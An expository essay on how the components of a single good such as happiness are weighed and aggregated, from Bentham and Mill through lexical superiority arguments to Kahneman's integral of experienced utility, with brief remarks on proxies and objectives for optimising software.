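# Measuring one intrinsic good such as happiness: how its components are combined, and what follows for objectives and proxy measures

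## Why a single good can still be hard to measure

An intrinsic good is good in itself, not only for what it leads to. Money is the usual contrast, since nobody would have a reason to want it if it could buy nothing. Value monism is the view that there is only one fundamental intrinsic good, and pleasure or happiness is the best-known candidate. Value pluralists think there are several, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. The dispute is at least as old as Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, in which Philebus says the good is pleasure and Socrates says it is thought and knowledge. By the end, Socrates and his partner Protarchus agree that the best life mixes the two.

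Even if happiness is the only thing that counts, as one form of monism holds, it can still be hard to measure because it has several components. Comparing two lives or two policies then means finding which has more happiness. But a happy afternoon has some calm in it, some joy and usually a little pain, and "more" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how much of one makes up for how much of another. Philosophers, psychologists, animal welfare researchers and economists have all had to make such decisions, as have the people who build artificial agents to pursue a numerical goal.

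### One good and its many bearers

Monists can call many things good, including beauty, knowledge and hot baths. Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) distinguishes basic intrinsic value from derivative intrinsic value. A person's life can be good for her in itself, and not as a means to anything further, yet owe its goodness to the events that make it up. Monists and pluralists disagree only about basic value. In the monist view described by Elinor Mason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), painting a picture produces some units of beauty, which in turn produce units of value. Reading a book likewise produces knowledge, which produces value.

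Heathwood's test for whether a theory has one basic good or several is to ask what makes each good thing good. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only basic good, says that the pleasure of a morning coffee and the pleasure of finishing a logic proof are both good because they are pleasures. On this view, the fact that one is a pleasure of taste does not help explain why it is good. Someone who thinks pleasure and knowledge are both basic goods has to give two answers, and grouping them into a single category called "pleasure or knowledge" does not change that. Differences in amount are compatible with monism, the view that there is only one basic good. In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker (2016) imagines a philosopher who lists episodes with ten units of pleasure and episodes with eleven as separate entries, and points out that these are only degrees of one property.

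The test shows that some theories that sound monistic are not. "Well-being" is a singular noun, but Mason warns that people may use it for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Someone who uses it that way and holds that well-being is the only value is a monist in name only. "Pleasure" may have the same problem, since it covers both intellectual and sensual experiences, which John Stuart Mill divided into higher and lower pleasures. Mason also reports a dilemma described by the philosopher Ruth Chang. The simpler a monist makes the good, the less of the complexity of real choices she can explain, but adding complexity brings her closer to pluralism.

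### Bentham's seven circumstances

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and hedonist, tried to spell out what the amount of a pleasure depends on. Chapter IV of his *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contains a list of seven "circumstances". Four concern a pleasure or pain by itself, for one person:

- its intensity;
- its duration;
- its certainty or uncertainty;
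- its propinquity, meaning how near it is in time.

To judge an act, Bentham adds fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. His seventh factor is extent, the number of people the pleasure or pain reaches. He notes that, strictly speaking, fecundity and purity belong to the act, not the pleasure. He counts the later pleasures and pains separately, so also raising the value of the first pleasure for its fecundity would count the later pleasures twice.

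To apply the procedure, an evaluator starts with one person whom the act affects and assigns a value to each pleasure and pain that the act seems to produce, both at first and afterwards. The evaluator subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure, does the same for everyone else affected, and combines the balances. This is an aggregation rule, a rule that turns amounts of the components into one amount of the good. A component here is any part or feature that adds to the total or subtracts from it.

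Bentham says to "put a value on each pleasure" but does not explain how to weigh intensity against duration, so it is unclear whether doubling a pleasure's intensity and halving its length would leave its value unchanged. One could multiply the two, but the chapter contains no such formula and no unit of intensity. Bentham defends his list by pointing to the way people price land, where a longer, surer or earlier possession is worth more. He concedes that nobody pricing land considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. His evidence from ordinary practice therefore covers duration, certainty and nearness, but not intensity. He did not expect legislators or judges to carry out the whole calculation every time, but wanted them to keep it in view and come as close as they could. That is reasonable advice for a long calculation,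 but less helpful when one of the terms is undefined.

### Do trade-offs need a common measure?

One well-known argument for monism starts from trade-offs. Suppose friendship and knowledge are both fundamental goods, and someone must give up some of one to get more of the other. She needs to know how much of one makes up for losing a unit of the other. If there is no principled exchange rate, her choice is arbitrary. If there is one, something must determine it, and whatever friendship and knowledge both supply begins to look like the real good, with the two of them only sources of it. Both possibilities seem to count against pluralism.

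Bernard Williams rejected the premise that nobody can rationally weigh two considerations without a third by which to compare them. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". He points out that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating either as an instance of some further kind. A town council does this, perhaps sensibly, when it pays extra for a handsome bridge.

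Chang calls two goods incommensurable if they have no common unit, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. People can often compare goods that have no common unit. For example, Heathwood remarks that it is surely better to understand Einstein's theory of relativity than to enjoy one lick of a lollipop.

Williams's reply shows that people can weigh these goods without there being one good underneath, but it leaves open how anyone should weigh the closer cases. Some pluralists appeal to practical wisdom, a trained judgement that reaches verdicts without a formula. James Griffin proposed a "super-scale" of worth to one's life, meant to rank goods without being a further good itself, but Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether this is anything more than a value under another name. Adding the goods together does not help either. Tucker compares a sum of two distinct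 kinds of goodness to the sum of someone's temperature in Fahrenheit and his IQ, which is a number but doesn't measure either one.

Monists have less of an advantage here than the trade-off argument suggests. If pleasure is the only good, then every trade is between pleasures, but this doesn't establish that pleasures share a unit of measurement. Franz Brentano, a philosopher writing around 1900, thought it foolish to suppose that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times, would equal the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood is not sure Brentano was right, and adds that even if he was, one pleasure could still be stronger than another or equal to it. That is true, but a monist who settles for such comparisons still has no common unit, and so is in the same position as Williams's pluralist.

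### Regret for the lesser good

Pluralists also have an argument based on regret. In his 1990 book *Plural and Conflicting Values*, Michael Stocker considers a choice between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach makes for the better day, the sunbather may reasonably regret missing the understanding she would have gained from the discussion. Heathwood compares this with a choice between a medium and a large chocolate milkshake, where someone who rightly takes the large one has no reason to regret missing the medium one. Stocker argues that if monism were true, every choice would be between more and less of the same thing, as with the milkshakes. Since regret is sometimes rational even after the better choice, he concludes that there must be more than one kind of value.

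In a 1996 article, Thomas Hurka answers with a case that Hooker (1996) recounts in a review. You can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten units to another. You rightly give the ten, but the first person then has nothing, and the five units he would have had are not contained in the other person's ten. There is therefore something to regret, even though pleasure is the only good involved. Choosing the large milkshake over the medium one gives no such reason for regret, because the large one includes everything in the medium one. In his response to critics, Hurka (1996) extends the point to pleasures at different times and to pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. For there to be something to regret, the forgone good must be a different instance of a good, but it can be of the same kind.

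Stocker (1996) was not persuaded. He could not see how someone could regret having watched *Fargo* at one cinema when the same pleasure was on offer at another, though those are different instances too. He argued that if it matters that a pleasure would have been this person's and not that one's, then each person counts separately, which is already pluralism. He also pointed out that pluralism can be hidden in what he calls the function, the rule that leads from amounts of good to a verdict about what to do. A theorist can list a single good and put all the differences into the function, for instance by giving a pleasure more weight when it goes to one's own child.

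Hurka replied that the number of values in a theory depends only on its account of goodness, and that a theory is monistic if it gives the same explanation for why every good thing is good. Mason argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hurka has explained a kind of regret but not specifically moral regret, because for a hedonist "pleasure for A" is not a value in addition to pleasure. She calls the result an impasse.

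Hurka seems right that regret does not prove pluralism, but Stocker's remark about the function matters more to anyone who has to produce a score. A score that counts only pleasure but gives some pleasures double weight ranks every option the same way as one that treats those pleasures and the rest as separate goods, traded at two to one. Either way, anyone checking the score has to look at the weights.

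### Scales, weights and two afternoons

Before anyone can choose multipliers, there is a question about what the numbers mean. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types. As David Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, the types differ in which changes of the numbers leave them equally legitimate, in the way that inches and centimetres serve equally well for length. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a short summary of his classification, gives the standard examples:

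- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order carries information, and any relabelling that keeps the order will do.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences carry information as well, but the zero is a convention.
- On a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in Kelvin, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios carry information too.

Only with a true zero, as the textbook *Introductory Statistics* puts it, does it make sense to claim that a person with a score of 30 has twice as much of something as a person with 15. (Statisticians dispute how far these types should govern the choice of methods, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, are among the critics. The arithmetic of adding scores does not depend on that quarrel.)

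Bentham's procedure adds up pleasures, so it needs a scale with a true zero. Three pleasures rated 4 each total 12, and five pleasures rated 2 each total 10. Adding 2 to every rating, which an interval scale permits, changes the totals to 18 and 20 and reverses their order. Researchers who add up ratings of moments over time face the same problem.

Suppose happiness is the only good, and someone rates two afternoons for calm, joy and pain, scoring pain as a negative number.

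| | Calm | Joy | Pain | Total, equal weights | Total, joy counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon A | 7 | 2 | −1 | 8 | 10 |
| Afternoon B | 3 | 8 | −4 | 7 | 15 |

A wins by 8 to 7 with equal weights, but B wins by 15 to 10 if joy counts double. B goes ahead as soon as a point of joy counts for more than seven-sixths of a point of calm. The result is nearly as sensitive to the weight given to pain. If calm and joy count the same, A stays ahead only while a point of pain counts for more than two-thirds of a point of calm. The ratings are the same throughout, and a monist can accept any of these weights, because the claim that happiness is the only good doesn't determine which weights are right.

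Choosing equal weights still means choosing an exchange rate, one point of joy for one point of calm, so it isn't a neutral choice. The result depends on the size of the points. If the person had rated joy in units half the size, her joy scores would have been 4 and 16, and B would have won by 15 to 10 with equal weights. The problem is worse if her joy ratings are merely ordinal, because then only their order matters. She could just as well have given B's joy a 10 instead of an 8, and B would have won by 9 to 8.

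Adding the components together is also a choice. Someone who refuses any afternoon with pain worse than −3 will pick A whatever the weights. G. E. Moore, a monist about goodness, thought that the value of a whole can depend on how its parts combine and need not equal the sum of their values.

### The good, the measure, the proxy and the objective

In the example, the good is the happiness of the afternoon, and the measure is the total calculated from the ratings and weights. A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or maximises in place of the good because nobody can observe it directly. Even the person's own ratings are a proxy for how she felt, and a count of how often she laughed would be a cruder one. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train an optimising agent to increase. If a programmer wrote software to plan the afternoons with the highest total, that total would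 be the software's objective, and happiness would affect the plans only through the total.

Weights that do little harm when a person compares two afternoons she has already had can do much more when software uses them to design new ones. If joy counts double, adding one point of joy raises the score even when it brings almost two more points of pain. An afternoon with joy of 10, no calm and pain of −9 then scores 11, which is higher than afternoon A, although it would score only 1 with equal weights. The plan is a good one if joy really is worth that much, but if the programmer chose the weight for convenience, the software may give someone a painful afternoon that the joy doesn't make up for.

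A proxy for happiness also tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, laughter may ordinarily track happiness well enough, but a host who is paid by the number of laughs can use laughing gas to get more of them, whether or not the guests are happier.

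## Mill's higher and lower pleasures

A hedonist who wants to compare the pleasure of a good meal with that of solving a hard problem has to identify something measurable that the two have in common. Both are pleasures in the broad sense that philosophers use, which includes all joy, liking and enjoyment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005). But the meal is warm, salty and filling, and solving the problem has none of these qualities.

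### What a meal and a solved problem share

Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, calls this difficulty the heterogeneity objection and collects several statements of it. Derek Parfit compared quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality in all of them. Fred Feldman contrasted the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Pains vary as much, since grief feels nothing like a bee sting. If pleasures share no property, nobody can rank them by how much of it they have. Yet people do rank them, and Moen points out that it makes sense to say bread is less pleasant to eat than cookies and more pleasant than flour.

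One answer, from G. E. Moore, is that pleasure is a single feeling that the meal and the solution both cause. This would make measurement simplest, because a unit could be a set strength of that feeling lasting for a set time. But the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for such a feeling in his own experience and could not find it. Heathwood adds in *Hedonism* that a creature might have the supposed feeling without being at all drawn to it, and it would be odd to say that such a creature was enjoying itself. Some philosophers still defend the view, including Bramble, who thinks that nothing can benefit people without changing how their experience feels (*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*).

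Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound different, but a listener can say which is louder. Crisp doubts this in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a workshop paper, because a listener can hear the loudness in both sounds, whereas nothing similar stands out when we attend to a meal and then to a solved problem. Moen defends the dimension view and treats pleasure and pain as the two sides of that dimension. He describes someone who enjoys the first four slices of bread, feels neutral about the next two and suffers if he goes on past the seventh.

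If Moen is right, the scale has the natural zero that adding pleasures requires, but it doesn't yet have a unit. Similarly, a listener can be certain that a horn is louder than a bell without knowing how many times louder it is.

According to attitude theories, pleasures have in common the way people respond to them. Heathwood has proposed that a sensation is a sensory pleasure if and only if the person who has it wants, for its own sake, to be having it at that moment. Feldman also explains pleasure by an attitude. The meal and the solution can then feel very different and still be placed on a common scale, which is the strength of the liking or wanting. Heathwood thinks this also explains how people can compare a pleasure with a pain, since wanting an experience and wanting to be rid of one both vary in strength.

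Crisp, who favours a theory of this kind in the 2003 paper, sketches a unit for it: one minute of an experience that the person prefers, with a given strength, to having no experience. He also says that strength of desire has more than one aspect. A desire may be strong because the person would pass up many other attractions to satisfy it, or because she would be very disappointed if she failed. Someone might pass up more to solve a problem and yet be more disappointed by a spoiled dinner. To put both pleasures on one scale, she would again face the question of weights, because she would have to decide how much each aspect counts.

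Moen objects more basically that attitude theories reverse the explanation. People want pancakes because pancakes are pleasant to eat, but on the attitude view that would mean only that they want pancakes because they want them. He also thinks people can have a mild pain without wanting it to stop. These are serious objections to defining pleasure by attitudes, but they matter less for estimating how much pleasure there is, provided that liking usually rises and falls with it.

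*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) distinguishes ranking experiences by how pleasant they are from ranking them by how much they add to the value of a life. A hedonist can accept a single scale of pleasantness and still deny that value rises in step with it.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill answered critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit only for swine. Earlier utilitarians had replied that intellectual pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill agreed, but thought they could also have said that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable in themselves.

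Mill proposed finding out which of two pleasures is more desirable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", Mill says it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. If they disagree, the majority decides.

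Mill relied on the same judges to compare quantities of pleasure and pain. "Neither pains nor pleasures are homogeneous," he wrote, and he could see no way to tell which of two pains is sharper, or whether a pleasure is worth a particular pain, except by asking people who have felt both. Bentham had not specified how much of one pleasure or pain offsets another. Mill's use of experienced people's preferences is an advance because it provides a procedure for deciding this.

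Mill's evidence for the ranking is weaker. He says that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to be a fool. Those are choices between whole ways of living. A woman who would never give up the ability to read may still put down her novel when lunch is ready, so we can't infer from her refusal how many lunches she would trade for an hour of reading. No judge has tried an unlimited quantity of a lower pleasure, either.

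Mill knew that people acquainted with both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower. He attributed this to weakness of character, or to the loss of a capacity for nobler feelings, which he thought was easily lost. Both surely happen, but if he allows no other explanation, nobody's choice of a lower pleasure could ever count against his ranking. Using the test fairly would require a way to identify competent judges without looking at what they choose.

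### Is Mill still a monist?

Moore thought Mill's view was inconsistent with hedonism. Crisp describes a dilemma many critics have pressed. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, they differ from lower ones only in intensity or duration, and quality adds nothing. If they are better because they are, say, nobler, then nobility seems to be a second good. A pluralist reader takes Mill to have accepted a second good without admitting it.

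Heathwood would presumably count Mill as a monist by Heathwood's own test of what makes each good thing good, though he isn't sure what the intuitive answer is. Crisp offers a fuller defence. Someone who explains why she enjoyed a glass of lemonade will mention that it was cool and sweet, so even a simple bodily pleasure depends on qualities. If asked about *Pride and Prejudice*, she will mention its wit and its characters, and she may add that she could never enjoy lemonade as much as the novel, however long the drink lasted. Crisp holds that the wit explains why she enjoys the novel so much, but that only the enjoyment makes reading it good for her.

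This position is consistent, but "as much" has an unusual meaning here. If the amount of enjoyment were intensity multiplied by time, a long enough drink would give as much enjoyment as the novel. Crisp's reader therefore needs a different rule for converting minutes of enjoyment into an amount, one that keeps the amount below a limit however long the enjoyment lasts.

### Lexical superiority

Most goods that people trade have what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the Archimedean property: for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. For example, someone may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but a few extra days in Copenhagen would probably change her mind. The name comes from the fact that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to at least as much as any larger number.

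One component is lexically superior to another if some amount of it outweighs any amount of the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish a strong form, in which even the smallest amount of the superior component is enough, from a weak form, in which a larger amount may be needed. W. D. Ross thought virtue was superior to pleasure in the strong sense. James Griffin suggested the weak form when he wrote that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years that are barely worth living. Some people hold similar views about extreme pain.

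"Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow. Someone who ranked lives this way would compare the higher pleasures in each life first and consider lower pleasures only to break a tie. If higher pleasure can vary by any amount, however slight, exact ties will almost never occur, so food, warmth and sleep would hardly ever affect which life ranked higher, except by making higher pleasures possible. The weak form avoids this, since a tiny gain in higher pleasure need not outweigh a great deal of comfort.

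### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp uses an example to test whether people believe in lexical superiority. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful, popular and successful, and die at seventy-seven. The alternative is the life of an oyster, which has only mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

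Suppose each year of Haydn's life scores 1,000 points and each year of the oyster's scores 1. If a life's value is the sum of its yearly scores, Haydn's 77 years are worth 77,000 points. The oyster's life matches that total after 77,000 years and then exceeds it. Giving Haydn more points per year only postpones this. Anyone who would choose Haydn's life however long an oyster life the angel offers must either reject adding the scores or find something in Haydn's life that the points leave out.

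Parfit described a similar choice between a century of extremely high quality and an eternity that is always barely worth living, in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He judged the century better, although he granted that each day of the eternity would have some value. His Repugnant Conclusion uses people in place of years. If only total welfare matters, then for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

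Preferring Haydn's life to the oyster's doesn't prove that his pleasures are of a superior kind. His life also contains great achievements, and Crisp allows that people may prefer it because they think creativity is good in itself. That would be a reason for pluralism. A cleaner test would compare the oyster with someone who has seventy-seven years of intense pleasure but achieves nothing, and people might then be less sure of their preference.

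Crisp also considers a second offer, in which the angel will alter the soul's desires so that, even with full knowledge of both lives, it would want the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than Haydn's, and would go on wanting them throughout its life as an oyster. If pleasure depends on the strength of desire, this makes the oyster's life more pleasant, and Crisp accepts that it would then be the better life for that soul. This concession matters a great deal to anyone who plans to maximise total pleasure, because on this theory one way to raise the total is to change what people want until something plentiful and easy to supply satisfies them.

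### One number or two

If higher and lower pleasures both vary continuously, someone who ranks lives lexically cannot give each life a single score so that better lives always score higher. This result is usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu. To prove it, suppose that such scores do exist. Let *h* be the amount of higher pleasure in a life and *l* the amount of lower pleasure, where each can be any number from 0 to 1.

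1. For each value of *h*, the life with *l* = 1 is better than the life with *l* = 0, so it has a higher score. There is a gap between the two scores.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers.
3. A life with more higher pleasure is better even if it has no lower pleasure at all. So the gap for a larger *h* lies entirely above the gap for a smaller one, and each value of *h* has a fraction to itself.
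4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but no list can include every number from 0 to 1. There are too few fractions for all the values of *h*, so the scores cannot exist.

Two numbers can represent this ranking if we compare *h* first and use *l* only to break ties. One number is also enough if the amounts come in whole units. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite a theorem that real-number scores exist whenever the ranking's levels can be put in a list, even an infinite one. One such score is *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1). The first lower unit adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Any number of lower units adds less than 1 in total, so one extra unit of higher pleasure always outweighs them. But this score is not a weighted sum, because the value of a lower unit depends on how many there are already.

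A weighted sum with a very large weight is a different view. If one unit of higher pleasure counts for a million units of lower pleasure, then a million and one lower units outweigh it. This might make no difference in an ordinary life. If nobody can have more than half a million units of lower pleasure, they can never outweigh one whole unit of higher pleasure. Mill's phrase about the quantity that people's "nature is capable of" commits him only to this claim about amounts a person can have. The difference matters when somebody adds up pleasure over very many people or years, or gives an artificial agent a single reward number to increase.

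Giving higher pleasures infinite weight works no better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities* (2005), point out that a small chance of an infinitely valuable prize is itself infinitely valuable, so a one per cent chance of reading Austen would be worth as much as a ninety-nine per cent chance. Scoring higher and lower pleasures separately, and comparing the higher scores first, ranks the ninety-nine per cent chance above the one per cent chance.

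### A sequence of small steps

In 2002 the philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued that no pleasure is lexically superior to another. It seems possible to arrange a long series of pleasures, from a very intense one to a very mild one, with each only slightly less good than the one before. Ryberg argued that if the first pleasure is superior to the last, then some pleasure in the series must be superior to the one right after it. He rejected such superiority because this is hard to believe of two pleasures that are almost the same.

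Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that this reasoning fails for the strong form. Their example has three objects, here called X, Y and Z, with values 5, 3 and 2. Each extra copy of an object adds half as much value as the one before.

| | One | Two | Three | Limit, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One X is worth 5, and no number of Zs is worth more than 4, so X is strongly superior to Z. But X is not strongly superior to Y, because three Ys are better than one X, and Y is not strongly superior to Z, because three Zs are better than one Y. Ryberg had assumed that a superior object must be infinitely better than an inferior one, which would be true if values added up.

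In this example, three Zs are better than one Y, yet replacing each Y in a collection of three Ys with three Zs lowers the collection's value from 5.25 to just under 4. The example therefore violates Independence, a principle which implies that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if Independence holds, Ryberg is right about the strong form: some item in the series must be strongly superior to its neighbour. They also give Karsten Klint Jensen's proof that under Independence, weak superiority always turns into strong superiority. If some number of lower units is at least as good as one higher unit, then twice as many are at least as good as two higher units, and the same holds for any number of higher units, so the higher good is not even weakly superior. A hedonist who adds up values therefore cannot accept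 weak superiority without also accepting strong superiority.

Giving up Independence does not protect the weak form from Ryberg's argument. In the table, two Xs are worth more than any number of Ys, and two Ys are worth more than any number of Zs, so both steps involve weak superiority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that at least one step must. Suppose some number of Xs is worth more than any number of Zs. If that number of Xs is also worth more than any number of Ys, X is weakly superior to Y. If it isn't, some number of Ys is worth at least as much as those Xs, and so is worth more than any number of Zs, which makes Y weakly superior to Z. The same reasoning applies to a series of any finite length.

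The proof assumes that any two options can be compared and that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Comparability is doubtful for pleasures as different as a cigar and a symphony. But dropping that assumption doesn't remove the problem, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result without it. Somewhere in the series there will still be a pleasure of which some amount is not worse than any amount of the pleasure next to it.

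Applying this to Mill means finding a series of pleasures from reading *Pride and Prejudice* down to drinking lemonade. Such a series would plainly exist if pleasures differed only in intensity and duration. Mill can say that pleasures also differ in kind, and that at some point in the series the pleasure of understanding the novel disappears. But understanding can fade gradually, as a reader misses one more joke or forgets one more character. Mill would then have to accept that, at some stage, enough reading in which the reader gets a particular joke is better than any amount of reading in which the reader misses it.

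In 2005 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed with each other about what to conclude. One can give up superiority, or keep it and accept that it may hold between two things of nearly equal value. *Millian superiorities and the repugnant conclusion* (Klint Jensen, 2008) argues that weak superiority is not a radical difference in value if values are not additive. In their later chapter, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the answer may depend on what one counts as good. Superiority between two slightly different intensities of pleasure seems hard to accept, but superiority may be less troubling for someone who counts achievement or knowledge as goods. If so, the argument is a bigger problem for monists about pleasure than for pluralists. It doesn't refute either view, since both can accept superiority between things of nearly equal value, but it makes lexical superiority much less natural than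 it seemed from the example of Haydn and the oyster alone.

### Diminishing marginal value

A monist can choose Haydn's life over the oyster's without claiming that his pleasures are of a special kind. She can say that pleasure is the only good but that each further unit of mild pleasure adds less value than the one before. Suppose a year still starts at 1,000 points for Haydn and 1 for the oyster, but each successive year in either life counts for 99.99 per cent of the previous one. Haydn's seventy-seven years are then worth about 76,700 points. The oyster's total never reaches 10,000, so Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives. About 1,054 oyster years are still worth more than a single year of Haydn's life, but no number of oyster years is worth more than eleven years of his.

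Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar, thinks a hedonist cannot say this. He argues that if pleasure is all of one kind, each unit of it contributes as much value as every other, so values must add up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that his premise has two meanings. It could mean that equal units in a collection have equal shares of its total value, or that adding a unit has the same effect whether there are already five units or ten. The first does not imply the second, and hedonism as Riley defines it requires only the first.

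The reply works, but the monist can no longer say that the life with more pleasure is always better, unless she also changes how she measures the amount of pleasure. An oyster that lives for 100,000 years has 100,000 units of pleasure and Haydn has 77,000, yet the rule ranks Haydn's life higher.

Griffin objected that diminishing value is the wrong explanation. He thought that some values, "even remaining constant, cannot add up to some other value", and called this a suspension of addition. For example, the oyster never gets bored, so its last year feels exactly like its first. If it did get bored, the yearly ratings would already reflect the drop in pleasure. A hedonist who says that the last year is worth less therefore needs a reason unrelated to how the year feels, and it isn't clear what that reason could be.

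Griffin's alternative is stated differently but would lead to much the same score. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report another proof by Klint Jensen, which applies whenever single-number scores exist. If enough of Haydn's years are better than any number of the oyster's, the score for those Haydn years is finite, and the oyster's score must stay below it however long the oyster lives. Extra oyster years must therefore eventually add less and less to the score, even if Griffin is right that each year is worth the same. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which explanation the person who assigned them believed.

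Whoever sets a ceiling also has to decide how finely to divide pleasures into kinds. Suppose the oyster enjoys warmth for tens of thousands of years, then saltiness, then a gentle current, and so on through eight mild pleasures. If all of these count as one kind, the total stays under 10,000. If each has its own ceiling and the totals are added, they can come close to 80,000, and the oyster's life scores higher than Haydn's.

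## Colonoscopy and cold-water experiments: adding up moments

The yearly points for Haydn and the oyster are imaginary. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that could supply real ones, "an ideally perfect instrument, a psychophysical machine" that would plot how much pleasure a person is feeling as a curve over time. The amount of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line.

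Bentham left open how to weigh intensity against duration. Taking the area settles this, because a pleasure half as intense counts the same if it lasts twice as long. Edgeworth only sketched the idea. More than a century later, in *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) worked out which assumptions make the area the right measure. They also described experiments in which people judged their own past pains by a very different rule.

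### Four kinds of utility

"Utility" can mean how an experience feels or how much it counts in a choice. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, thought economists had been too quick to drop the older meaning. He and his co-authors distinguish four quantities:

- *Instant utility* is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment.
- *Total utility* is the value of a whole episode, which an evaluator works out by rule from its instant utilities.
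- *Remembered utility* is the person's own later judgement of how good or bad the episode was.
- *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices.

They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and two toasters. One toaster gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which one he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, but using one feels very different from using the other.

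Researchers usually measure instant utility by asking people how they feel during an experience. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure with felt temperature. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral can change, but Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral feeling stays the same. That would give pleasure and pain the true zero that adding requires.

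Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, is less confident that the zero stays fixed. He imagines someone who gets rich, can now afford caviar, and no longer gets as much pleasure from tuna. If her rating for tuna falls, she may be enjoying it less or using the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. This problem matters much more over a lifetime than over a twenty-minute medical procedure.

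### From moments to a total

Suppose an evaluator has Edgeworth's curve for an episode and can join it end to end with the curve for another. Kahneman and colleagues propose four axioms about the total utility of such curves:

- Neutral periods add nothing. Joining a stretch that feels neither good nor bad to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Monotonicity: making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
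- Separability: replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.
- Cardinality: if two episodes both become better by the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same.

Anyone who accepts the axioms about neutral periods, monotonicity and separability must rank episodes by

total utility = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*

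where *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*. The function *v* converts ratings into values. It gives a neutral moment the value 0 and never gives a better moment a lower value than a worse one. The reverse is also true, since ranking episodes by such an integral satisfies all three axioms. With cardinality in place of separability, no conversion is necessary, and total utility is simply ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*, which is Edgeworth's area. (Both theorems also assume a kind of continuity and a maximum length of time.)

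The proof divides the available time into three or more equal intervals, each with a constant level of feeling. Because of separability, the ranking of what happens in one part of the time doesn't depend on what happens in the rest. An earlier theorem by Gorman shows that the overall ranking can then be represented by a sum with one term per interval. Neutral periods add nothing, so a single interval of pleasure surrounded by neutral time is worth the same wherever it falls. Each term must therefore depend on the level of feeling in the same way. Dividing the time more and more finely turns the sum into an integral.

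The axiom about neutral periods rules out giving less weight to later pleasures. If later pleasures counted for less, an uneventful hour before a concert would lower the value of the evening by delaying the music. The order of moments doesn't matter either, so only the time spent at each level of feeling affects the total.

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give a simpler argument for adding. If a course of nine painful daily injections is worse than a course of seven only by the pain of the two extra injections, then the natural measure of the suffering is the sum of the pain from each injection.

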